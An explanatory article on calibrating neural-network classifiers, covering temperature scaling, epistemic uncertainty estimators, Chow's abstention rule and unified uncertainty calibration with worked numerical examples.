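# Lowering a classifier's confidence with a separate uncertainty estimator, and how far the estimator can be trusted

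## Confidence, calibration and the decision to abstain

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as a photograph to a species or a scan to a diagnosis. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which output a confidence with each answer. This is the probability the network gives to its chosen class, and it is often far too high on inputs unlike the training data. For example, a network trained only on cats and dogs has to split its probability between those two classes even for a picture of a lorry, and nothing in its training prevents it from giving "dog" 98%.

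One remedy is to use an epistemic estimator, which is any procedure that estimates how little the model knows about each input. Engineers can use the resulting score to change the confidence (tempering) or to withhold the answer and perhaps pass the case to a person (abstention). *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. Both uses depend on the score being accurate. It can be wrong in size, which leaves the corrected confidence too high or makes it too low. It can also be wrong in order, ranking some unfamiliar inputs as better known than familiar ones.

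### Confidence and calibration

The last layer of the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the sum:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network picks the first class with confidence 0.844. The probabilities always add up to one over the listed classes, with no output for "none of these".

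A classifier is calibrated if its confidences match observed frequencies: of 100 answers given at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. With finite data nobody can check this at every exact value, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and it then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. Here is an invented classifier with 1,000 predictions and bins 0.2 wide (the lowest bin is empty):

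| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.060 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.092, or 9.2%, which is ordinary for an uncorrected network of the 2010s. Guo and colleagues measured ECE with 15 bins on image and text classifiers and typically found values between 4 and 10%. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, reached 16.53%.

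ECE can miss miscalibration when overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. Suppose one bin holds 100 familiar inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones, all at confidence 0.8, and the classifier is right on 95 of the familiar inputs and 65 of the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy in the bin is 160 out of 200, or 0.8, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the classifier is 15 points underconfident on the familiar inputs and 15 points overconfident on the unfamiliar ones. ECE also depends on how one draws the bins, as Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) point out in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

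Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label, and it is computed without bins. An example contributes 0.11 to the total if its true label was given probability 0.9, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01, so a few confident mistakes can dominate the total. Expected NLL is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true class probabilities.

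Networks usually train on NLL too, which makes their overconfidence a little puzzling. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing the probabilities of those correct answers closer to one. In one of their CIFAR-100 runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while test NLL got worse, so the network became more accurate even as its probabilities became less reliable. They do not claim to have established the cause, and the problem varies more between networks than their paper suggested. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, newer architectures are often better calibrated right after training than the ones that made the subject popular.

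### One temperature for every input

The standard repair is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by a single positive number T before the softmax:

new confidence = the largest entry of softmax(z / T)

With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629. A T below 1 raises the confidence instead. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same. Choosing T means minimising NLL on held-out labelled data, which takes a fraction of a second.

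Temperature scaling is crude but works very well. On the 110-layer CIFAR-100 network, it reduced ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits a full linear transformation of the logits and so has about ten thousand parameters on this task, raised ECE to 25.49%. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) gives part of the reason to prefer temperature scaling, which is that no other linear rescaling of the logits always preserves the predicted class. It also points out that if the classifier gets every held-out example right, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which means full confidence in every answer. With a small held-out set, this can happen by chance, and the simplest protection is to forbid temperatures below 1.

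Guo and colleagues assume that training, held-out and test data come from the same distribution. That assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which accuracy and calibration both worsened under shift, and Gillis and Trappenberg warn that calibrated confidence can still be "confidently wrong" in such cases.

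Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature T spreads out the predicted distribution for every input, as measured by entropy and most other measures of uncertainty, and lowering T sharpens it. A single T therefore moves all confidences in the same direction, except those where the classes are tied. If a model is underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones, any change to T that helps one group hurts the other, whatever data T was fitted on.

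A two-class classifier might have confidence 0.80 on familiar inputs and be right 90% of the time, but have confidence 0.95 on unfamiliar inputs and be right 60% of the time. Fitting the temperature T on familiar data alone gives T = 0.63. This raises confidence on familiar inputs to 0.90, which matches their accuracy, but also raises confidence on unfamiliar inputs to 0.99. Choosing T = 2 to reduce the overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs lowers their confidence only to 0.81, still 21 points too high. It also lowers confidence on familiar inputs, which was already too low, to 0.67.

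Mixing both groups into the held-out data doesn't solve this. Mattei and Loureiro show that, at the fitted temperature, the average NLL observed on the held-out set equals the average NLL predicted by the model's own probabilities. Because these averages cover the whole set, excess confidence on some inputs can cancel a lack of it on others, as it did inside the ECE bin. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) build a small artificial example in which the model is overconfident outside the range of the training data and slightly underconfident within it. They argue that too much regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) tends to produce this pattern in practice. It is harder to say how common the pattern is in deployed systems, but wherever it occurs, the correction needs some information about the individual input.

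### Noise and ignorance

That information is supposed to be about only one of two kinds of uncertainty. Heiss and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts whether a house will sell within a month from its price and floor area alone. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or overlap in the labels and remains however much data one collects. The model may also have no good basis for a prediction about a house ten times larger than any in its records. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and which records of similar houses would reduce.

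The house example also shows why the line between the two is open to dispute. Adding the location to the records would let the model predict much of what was previously noise.

An ensemble, several networks that someone has trained separately on the same task, offers a way to put numbers on both. For a given input, average the members' class probabilities and compute the entropy of the average, where the entropy of a distribution p is −Σ p_k log p_k. That is the total uncertainty. It splits exactly into two parts:

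entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the individual networks' predictions represents aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information between the label and the choice of network represents epistemic uncertainty and measures how much the networks disagree. It equals the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus their average entropy.

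If both members of a two-member ensemble give the first of two classes a probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is 1 bit. Each member's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. If one member gives the first class 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and its entropy is still 1 bit. But each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Heiss and colleagues compare the first case to several doctors who all feel too unsure to make a diagnosis, and the second to several doctors who make contradictory diagnoses. A patient would want to know which had happened, but the averaged probability is 0.5 in both cases.

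Mutual information can understate epistemic uncertainty when members disagree but each spreads its probability widely, which Gillis and Trappenberg report as a known weakness. For example, if the two members give a class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, they favour opposite classes, but the average member entropy is 0.88 bits and the mutual information is only 0.12 bits.

Ensembles are the most familiar epistemic estimators. The usual method is to train about five networks from different random starting points and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much their predictions differ, which takes roughly five times the compute of one network. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with a single network by repeating each prediction with different units randomly switched off. It takes less compute to train than an ensemble, but the resulting variants of the network are very similar, and it tends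 to understate uncertainty on inputs far from the training data.

Bayesian approximations use a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single set of weights. The exact distribution can be computed only for the simplest networks, so these methods sample from it or replace it with a simpler one, such as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights.

Distance and density methods use one ordinary network and measure how far an input's features, its internal representation in the network, lie from those of the training data. They need only one pass per input, but their reliability depends on how well the features separate unlike inputs. Evidential networks also need only one pass and output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. A small total of "evidence" is interpreted as high epistemic uncertainty.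 In their basic form, these networks can be overconfident on inputs very far from the training data.

An evidential network is a second-order predictor, meaning that it outputs a distribution over class probabilities rather than a single set of them. The spread of an ensemble's predictions serves the same purpose, but nothing in how an ensemble is built ensures that the spread is the right size. Heiss and colleagues note that batch size, learning rate and even the random starting point affect how much an ensemble's members differ, and people usually choose these settings without considering that effect. Researchers can, however, test an estimator of epistemic uncertainty for calibration, much as they test confidence.

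### When to answer

What makes a wrong number harmful is the decision that somebody hangs on it. Let a correct answer cost nothing, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost d. If the chosen answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining costs d for certain. Answering is the better choice when 1 − p ≤ d, which is to say

answer if p ≥ 1 − d, and otherwise abstain.

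Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the expected loss from answering is greater than d, the loss from abstaining. If an error has a loss of 1 and d = 0.1, one error is as bad as ten abstentions, and the classifier should answer only if its chance of being right is at least 0.9. An answer with a 0.95 chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.05, so the classifier gives it. At 0.85 the expected loss is 0.15, so the classifier abstains and takes a loss of 0.1 instead. At exactly 0.9 the two choices are equally good. If d is greater than the expected loss of a random guess, which is 0.5 with two classes, the classifier never abstains.

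Chow (1957) worked on machines that read printed characters and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), relates the error rate to the rejection rate under the best possible rule. The 1957 paper takes the noise statistics as given, but a neural network's user does not have them and has to use the network's own confidence in place of p.

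The substitution can substantially increase the total loss. If the 500 predictions in the last row of the calibration table each had a confidence of exactly 0.95, the rule with d = 0.1 would accept all of them. Only 83% are right, so it would make 85 errors, for a loss of 85, while abstaining on all 500 would give a loss of 50. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) points out that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

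An error in an estimated probability changes the decision only if it moves the input across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where once p exceeds 0.8, the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

In many applications nobody can name d, because that would mean deciding, for example, how many unnecessary referrals to a specialist are as bad as one missed tumour. One can instead describe the classifier by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its selective risk, the error rate among those it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is good at separating right answers from wrong ones, lowers selective risk too. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. One can then fix a tolerable risk and take the largest coverage that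 meets it, or fix the coverage and take the smallest risk.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that these two formulations and Chow's cost-based one all lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer when the expected loss on the input is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and treat ties by a fixed rule. A score therefore only needs to rank inputs correctly by expected loss. Its scale doesn't matter, because one can find the threshold on held-out data.

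Selective risk depends on how confidence orders the answers. If ten answers are ranked from most to least confident and the sixth, eighth and tenth are wrong, selective risk is 30% at full coverage, 25% at 80% coverage and zero at 50%. A perfect ordering, with all three errors at the bottom, would keep it at zero up to 70% coverage. If the tenth answer were instead ranked first, as a confident mistake on an unfamiliar input might be, selective risk at 50% coverage would be 20%, and no threshold would bring it below about 17%.

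Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a thesis on models that abstain, concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. This is strictly true of temperature scaling with two classes, because applying the same T to every input preserves their order by confidence and therefore the whole risk–coverage curve. Heiss and colleagues make the claim about standard calibration techniques in general, which is slightly too strong, because temperature scaling can change the order when there are three classes. For example, an input with probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 ranks above one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but at T = 0.5 their confidences become 0.51 and 0.63. Such swaps depend only on the logits, though, and a confident mistake on an unfamiliar input can have the same logits as a correct answer on a familiar one. No temperature can separate those two inputs, but an epistemic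 score could if it is higher for the mistake.

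## Making the temperature depend on the input

The most direct way to use an epistemic score is to set the temperature from it. Each input then gets its own temperature, which stays near 1 when the score is low and grows as the score rises. As with a single temperature for all inputs, the predicted class stays the same.

The hard part is choosing the divisor for a given score. For a two-class network, the divisor follows from probability theory if the score is the variance of the logit. Most other scores need a conversion factor that someone has to fit or choose.

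### MacKay's formula

A two-class classifier needs only one logit, a, and gives the first class the probability sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)). If the network's weights are uncertain, so is the logit. Suppose the logit has a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, MacKay (1992) argued that the classifier should output the average of sigmoid(a) over that distribution, rather than the usual sigmoid(m), which uses only the most probable weights. He called this correction "moderation", and it pulls the output towards 0.5.

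This average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The cumulative normal distribution Φ, evaluated at √(π/8) · a, has the same slope as the sigmoid at a = 0 and stays within 0.02 of it everywhere. The average of Φ over a normal distribution does have an exact formula. Working it out and then switching back to the sigmoid gives

confidence = sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

This is temperature scaling with T = √(1 + πv/8). For a logit with mean 4, the result depends on the variance as follows, with Chow's rule applied at a threshold of 0.9:

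| Variance used | Divisor | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.982 | answer |
| 2.5 | 1.41 | 0.945 | answer |
| 5.9 | 1.82 | 0.900 | either |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.858 | abstain |
| 40 | 4.09 | 0.727 | abstain |

At v = 10, numerical integration gives an exact average of 0.865, so the approximation is off by less than one percentage point. An error in v matters far more. If the true variance is 10 but the estimator reports 2.5, the confidence comes out at 0.945 and the classifier answers when it should abstain. The real chance of being right is 0.858, so answering has an expected loss of 0.142, compared with 0.1 for abstaining. The classifier still correctly abstains as long as the estimator underestimates the variance by no more than about 40%.

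Overestimating v does not change the decision on this input, because the classifier abstains whether v is 10 or 40. But on another input with the same mean and a true variance of 2.5, a reported variance of 10 would make the classifier abstain unnecessarily.

### Where the variance comes from

The Laplace approximation gets v from a network that someone has already trained in the ordinary way. It treats the weights as normally distributed around their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. If a small change to the weights would raise the loss sharply, the data have pinned those weights down and their variance is small. If the loss hardly changes, the variance is large. For a new input, let g be the gradient of the logit with respect to the weights. Then

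v = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

which is large when the logit depends on weights that the training data left loose. For a network with millions of weights, H is too big to invert, so practitioners simplify it or apply the method to the last layer only.

A model with a single weight w and logit a = wx shows both the benefit and the limit of this correction. If the trained weight is 2 and its variance is 2.5, an input x = 2 has m = 4 and v = 10, which gives the confidence of 0.858 from the table. An input x = 20 has m = 40 and v = 1,000, and the formula lowers its confidence from practically 1 to 0.882. This is a large improvement, but the confidence is still slightly higher than at x = 2. Because the mean and standard deviation of the logit grow in proportion, the corrected confidence levels off near 0.883 as the input becomes more extreme.

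Spectral-normalized neural Gaussian processes (SNGP) are meant to avoid this. They replace the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictions depend on how similar an input is to the training inputs. Far from the training data, the mean of the logit moves towards zero and the variance rises to a fixed maximum, so the confidence goes to about 0.5.

Like other methods based on distance, this works only if the network's features separate unlike inputs. Spectral normalisation helps with this in residual networks, whose layers add their input to their output, by limiting how much each hidden layer can change distances. SNGP then computes the variances with a Laplace approximation for the last layer. With more than two classes, it can apply a version of MacKay's formula to each logit, which may change the predicted class if the variances differ between classes.

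*Density-Softmax* (2023) calls a prediction distance-aware if some summary of its uncertainty reflects how far the input's features are from those of the training data. It describes this property as necessary for good uncertainty estimates, which seems right, but the property isn't sufficient. If the variance rose correctly with distance but was a quarter of the right size everywhere, the classifier would still answer in the case where the table shows it abstaining. How close Gaussian-process layers come to the right size on shifted data has to be measured.

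### Disagreement between parts of one input

Training several networks or estimating H takes a lot of computation. Denoodt and Oramas (2025), in *Efficient Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration via Variance-Based Smoothing*, get a cheaper score from inputs that contain the same information many times over. Any second of a recording, for example, may be enough to identify the speaker. Many convolutional networks already compute logits for each part of the input before pooling them into one prediction. The method takes the standard deviation of each class's logit across the parts and averages these over the classes to get a single score, s. It then divides the pooled logits by

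max(α(s + β), 1)

The shift β is usually negative. Denoodt and Oramas recommend setting it between minus the 50th and minus the 95th percentile of s on validation data, so that only unusual disagreement has an effect. The maximum keeps the divisor from falling below 1, because a divisor below 1 would raise the confidence.

They set the strength α by hand and consider any value from 1 to 5 reasonable. The choice can change the confidence a lot. Suppose s + β is 2 for an input with logits 4, 2 and 1. With α = 1 the divisor is 2 and the confidence falls from 0.844 to 0.629, but with α = 5 the divisor is 10 and the confidence falls to 0.391. They used α = 1 for radio signals and photographs and α = 5 for speech. They chose the settings for each dataset partly by looking at how uncertain the predictions became as they added noise.

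MacKay's formula needs no such number, because v is defined as the variance of the logit under uncertainty about the weights, and the factor π/8 follows from the calculation. The spread across parts of a recording may show that one input is more uncertain than another, but it has no natural unit from which to calculate how much to lower the confidence.

The experiments covered radio signals from 20 devices, speech from 251 people and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. On clean radio signals, the uncorrected network was right only about 65% of the time when its confidence was between 80% and 90%. Smoothing brought its accuracy and confidence much closer together, and ordinary temperature scaling also worked well. On clean speech, temperature scaling came closest to calibration, while smoothing left many correct answers with very low confidence.

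The method helps more on noisy inputs. At high noise levels, the uncorrected and temperature-scaled networks were both too confident in wrong answers. On radio signals, disagreement between the parts rose steadily as noise lowered the accuracy, and the smoothed predictions became uncertain at about the right rate. They did as well as Monte Carlo dropout, which needed ten passes through the network and more than eleven times the memory. On speech, dropout did better.

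The score also failed in ways that no choice of α could fix. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to speech, disagreement fell at first and then rose. The dip remained when they used fewer classes and longer or shorter parts. On CIFAR-10, geometric distortions of the whole image made disagreement fall as accuracy fell, so the score ranked harder inputs as easier. The lower limit on the divisor kept this from doing much damage, so the network behaved about as it would have without the correction.

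The score in the same formula can also come from the disagreement between the members of an ensemble. The formula then sets a temperature for the averaged logits, whereas other methods scale the disagreement separately. With ten networks, the ordinary ensemble had the lower ECE on clean or slightly noisy speech, but the ensemble smoothed by this temperature was much better at higher noise levels. In one very noisy example, the ordinary ensemble put its probability on a few speakers and gave the true one zero, while the smoothed ensemble spread its probability almost evenly over all 251. The average of ten sharp predictions can't be close to uniform over 251 speakers, because it concentrates the probability on at most about ten of them.

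### Distance from the training data

Earlier methods used unfamiliarity itself to set the temperature. In 2020, Li and Hoiem, in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tried

T(x) = T₀ + T₁ · novelty(x)

where the novelty score came from an existing detector of unusual images called ODIN and ran from 0 to 1. They tested it on inputs that were unfamiliar but still had a correct answer. One network, for example, learned to recognise gender from faces aged 18 to 59 and then had to classify children and older people. Its error rate rose from 2.8% to 14.7% and its ECE from 1.3% to 10.9%.

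The search for the best T₀ and T₁ usually set T₁ to zero, which removed the novelty term that should have helped here. Li and Hoiem suggest that the validation set, which came from the same source as the training data, contained too little novelty to show the benefit of a nonzero T₁. They then repeated the fit for gender recognition on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar faces, which they call cheating. With all three methods tuned on this mixture, novelty scaling had an NLL of 0.297, compared with 0.328 for a single temperature and 0.313 for an ensemble of ten calibrated networks. The novelty score was therefore useful, but its weight couldn't be set from familiar data alone. Li and Hoiem advise developers to collect a small validation set from a different source.

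*MACEst* (Green, Rowe and Polleri, 2021) computes confidence from the labelled examples nearest to the input, rather than starting from the classifier's own confidence. The classifier's error rate on these neighbours, with nearer ones counting more, represents aleatoric uncertainty, and their average distance from the input represents epistemic uncertainty. The confidence is a weighted sum of the two, normalised across the classes, with weights chosen to minimise ECE on held-out data.

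MACEst was tested on a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, which recognised handwritten digits with about 95% accuracy. On 10,000 images of pure noise, the standard calibration methods left most confidences above 0.5 and about 30% above 0.8. MACEst often gave about 0.1, the right value for a guess among ten digits. As noise was gradually added to real test data, MACEst's average confidence fell with accuracy to chance level, while the average confidence of the other methods levelled off at around 50%.

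These are easy cases for a method that measures distance, because noise is far from every digit. Results on seven ordinary datasets were mixed. MACEst had a lower ECE than temperature scaling on the digits (0.5% against 0.7%) but a higher one on a collection of newsgroup posts (5.1% against 3.2%). Many of the differences were within the margin of error. Green and colleagues attribute the weaker results on text to their crude measure of similarity. They did not test the method on deep networks, where choosing a good distance is harder.

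Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, return to dividing the logits, with a divisor that depends on distances measured inside the network. For each layer, they measure how far the input's features are from those of its k-th nearest training example, with k between 10 and 200 depending on the dataset. The divisor is a constant plus a weighted sum of these distances. They do not allow negative weights, since those would make the classifier more confident on outliers. Like Li and Hoiem, they fit the weights on familiar data only.

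This time it worked, at least on images that the researchers had corrupted artificially. They averaged ECE over clean images and five levels of corruption for twelve networks, and adding the distances to temperature scaling lowered it for every one. The size of the gain varied greatly:

| Network and dataset | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | With distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 34.41% | 11.54% | 6.49% |
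| BiT-M, ImageNet | 11.71% | 7.17% | 4.40% |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 10.50% | 4.47% | 3.48% |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-100 | 23.83% | 8.80% | 8.77% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 3.78% | 4.23% | 3.80% |

For the last network, a vision transformer, the distances only undid the harm from temperature scaling. Tomani and colleagues also combined their method with four other calibration methods, and with one of them it raised the ECE of the DenseNet121 from 11.02% to 15.01%.

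It isn't obvious why familiar data were enough to fit the distance weights but not the novelty weight. One likely reason is that ODIN computes its score from the softmax output, which the temperature already acts on, while the hidden layers contain information that the logits have lost. The tests also differed, since a blurred photograph of a known kind of object is unfamiliar in a different way than a face from a new age group.

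Later work has kept the idea but changed the measure of distance. *Density-Softmax* multiplies the logits by an estimate of how common the input's features are in the training data. As the features become rarer, the logits shrink towards zero and the probabilities become more equal. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) adjusts the temperature for each object a 3D detector finds, based on how far the density of the object's features is from the normal range. It fits the strength of this adjustment by minimising NLL on a calibration set, so the fit again depends on how much unfamiliar data that set contains.

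### Two temperatures and a boundary

*Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) uses one temperature to sharpen some predictions and another to soften the rest. The method averages each approximate Bayesian network's predictions over 80 random draws of its weights and measures uncertainty by the entropy of that average. This entropy measures total uncertainty, so the method has no separate epistemic score.

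The rule sharpens a prediction if its confidence is above 0.923 and softens it if its confidence is 0.9 or less. Between those values, it sharpens the prediction if the entropy is below 0.325 and softens it otherwise. The rule therefore sharpens a mistaken prediction made with confidence 0.98, regardless of what made the input difficult.

The two temperatures are chosen to bring entropy as close as possible to a target curve. For a given confidence, entropy is lowest when all the remaining probability is on one other class and highest when it is spread evenly over the others. With three classes and a confidence of 0.9, these limits are 0.325 and 0.394. The target is the lower limit for confidences above 0.9 and the upper limit for the rest. The boundary error is the average distance between entropy and this target. A low boundary error means that predictions have the intended shape, but not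 necessarily that their confidence matches their accuracy.

The results on three sets of medical images show the difference:

| Images | Classes | Boundary error before | After | ECE before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (56,542) | 3 | 1.44% | 0.79% | 0.56% | 1.00% |
| Retinas (3,662) | 5 | 7.37% | 7.22% | 8.62% | 8.55% |
| Skin lesions (7,470) | 7 | 4.23% | 3.92% | 9.25% | 7.54% |

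On the chest X-rays, the boundary error fell by almost half but ECE nearly doubled, whereas ordinary temperature scaling would have lowered ECE to 0.39%. This is to be expected, as Xu and colleagues say, because their method minimises the boundary error and not ECE. But a doctor who reads "95%" as a probability would still be better served by ordinary temperature scaling. On the skin lesions, ECE improved but remained high. The chest X-ray experiments used a single random seed, and the retina test set had only 367 images, too few for a 0.07-point change in ECE to mean much.

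The method did better at recognising unfamiliar images. The researchers gave the chest X-ray network 8,500 images of conditions that were not among its classes, such as a collapsed lung. Before the correction, a randomly chosen unfamiliar image had higher entropy than a randomly chosen familiar one 71.1% of the time, and afterwards 74.5%. Six methods based on feature distances scored 59% to 65% on the same measure. The unfamiliar X-rays came from the same public collection as the healthy ones in the training data, which may have made them look close to familiar images.

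With an abstention threshold of 0.9, the correction barely changes which inputs the classifier answers. Sharpening raises confidences that are already above the threshold, and softening lowers those already below it, so apart from the few predictions in the narrow band, almost all stay on the same side.

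## Treating abstention as an extra class: unified uncertainty calibration

Tempering changes the confidence but leaves the decision to abstain to a separate threshold. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) instead makes abstention one of the classifier's outputs. It adds an extra class, c + 1, to a network with c classes, for inputs that belong to none of them. The epistemic score supplies the logit for that class in the softmax.

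The method, U2C for short, works with any epistemic score and needs no out-of-distribution examples, because the fit uses only in-distribution data. This makes it easy to apply, but the score then has to provide the information about unfamiliar inputs that such examples would have given.

### The reject-or-classify rule

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz start from a common practice that they call reject-or-classify. An engineer computes the epistemic score u for a held-out set of familiar inputs and sets a threshold θ at the 95th percentile of those scores. The classifier then abstains if u(x) ≥ θ and otherwise gives its ordinary prediction, so it abstains on about 5% of familiar inputs. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz trace this rule to Chow, but unlike Chow's rule, reject-or-classify doesn't use the probability that the prediction is correct.

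In the paper's example, a network trained on cows and camels receives an unfamiliar input, a screwdriver. The output of reject-or-classify, written as probabilities for cow, camel and neither, might be (0.9, 0.1, 0) when the score is just below θ, but it is always (0, 0, 1) when the score is just above θ.

They object that the decision depends on the score alone. If the score is wrong, the classifier may reject a sharp photograph of a cow that it would have recognised easily, or accept a screwdriver, even when the logits favour the opposite decision. They also object that "neither" always gets a probability of 0 or 1, however close the score is to the threshold.

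Their remaining objection is that the score u and the logits are on different scales, and u may grow too slowly on unfamiliar inputs to outweigh the logits. This doesn't harm reject-or-classify, which uses only the order of the scores, but it rules out the simplest alternative, using u directly as the extra logit.

### From a score to a logit

U2C converts the score with a fitted function, here called g. The procedure has four steps:

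1. Fit an ordinary temperature on held-out familiar data and divide the c logits by it.
2. Compute u for the held-out inputs and find the 95th percentile, θ.
3. Change the label of every held-out input above θ to c + 1, whatever the input really is.
4. Choose a nonlinear function g that minimises NLL on the relabelled data when g(u) serves as the logit of class c + 1.

For a new input, the classifier appends g(u(x)) to its c logits and applies the softmax to all of them. Suppose the logits for cow and camel are 3 and 1:

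| Extra logit | Cow | Camel | Neither | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.881 | 0.119 | – | cow |
| 2 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | cow |
| 3 | 0.468 | 0.063 | 0.468 | tie |
| 4 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 0.705 | abstain |

The classifier abstains when the extra logit is larger than all the others. If a photograph's largest class logit is 6, for cow, the classifier abstains only if the extra logit is above 6, so strong evidence for a class can now outweigh a moderately high uncertainty score. This answers the objection that abstention depends on the uncertainty score alone.

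The extra logit reduces the probabilities of cow and camel by the same factor, so the odds between them stay at 7.4 to 1 in every row. A temperature of 2 would lower those odds to 2.7 to 1. Tempering therefore lowers confidence about which listed class is right, while U2C lowers confidence that any of them is. U2C is the better correction for a screwdriver, which belongs to no listed class, but for a badly blurred cow it moves probability to the extra class, which cannot be correct.

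Picking the largest of the c + 1 probabilities also fixes the penalty for abstaining on a familiar input at exactly the penalty for a wrong answer. At an extra logit of 2, the classifier predicts "cow" with a probability of 0.665, whereas Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.1 would require at least 0.9.

### Where the two rules disagree

Comparing the extra logit with the largest class logit, and the score with θ, gives four groups of inputs:

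| | U2C answers | U2C abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Reject-or-classify answers** | low score, high logits | low or moderate score, but still lower logits |
| **Reject-or-classify abstains** | high score, but still higher logits | high score, low logits |

Only the two groups on which the rules disagree can change the error rate. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz count an answer to an out-of-distribution input as an error, and also a refusal of a familiar one. Their first lemma then amounts to two subtractions:

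errors U2C saves on out-of-distribution inputs = share on which only U2C abstains − share on which only U2C answers

errors U2C saves on familiar inputs = share on which only U2C answers, and correctly − share on which only U2C abstains, and an answer would have been correct

Suppose that, of 1,000 out-of-distribution inputs, U2C alone abstains on 60 and alone answers 25. It then makes 35 fewer errors. Suppose also that, of 1,000 familiar inputs, U2C alone answers 20, getting 14 right, and alone abstains on 10, of which the network would have got 4 right. It then makes 10 fewer errors on these inputs.

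The paper's commentary on the lemma says that reject-or-classify does better when many familiar inputs fall into the group that only U2C answers. The formula implies the opposite, and the formula is correct. Refusing a familiar input always counts as an error here, so answering it can only help. (The proof in the appendix also exchanges the two groups for out-of-distribution inputs, although the lemma itself has them the right way round.)

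However, this advantage depends on the penalty for abstaining. In the example, 6 of the 20 extra answers are wrong, which gives a total penalty of 6. If the penalty for each abstention were 0.1 instead of 1, refusing all 20 would give a total of 2.

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call the group with high scores and still higher logits the "Dunning-Kruger" region, because the network has seen little data there but is very confident anyway. An epistemic score would be most useful on these inputs, but in U2C the higher logits outweigh it. This can happen with a linear classifier, whose logits grow without limit as the input becomes more extreme. If they reach 40 and 0 while the extra logit levels off at 10, the classifier answers with practically full confidence, whereas reject-or-classify would have abstained. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz note that for a linear two-class model this region stays bounded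 if the score grows faster than the logits. That is a condition on the estimator, and fitting g on familiar data cannot guarantee that it holds far from those data.

A second lemma compares the rules by NLL. When reject-or-classify rejects a familiar input, it gives the true class a probability of zero, so the NLL is minus the logarithm of zero, which is infinite. The same happens when it classifies an out-of-distribution input as a familiar class. U2C's NLL is always finite. In the example with logits 3 and 1, a cow rejected at an extra logit of 4 adds 1.35 to the NLL, and a screwdriver classified as a cow at an extra logit of 2 adds 1.41.

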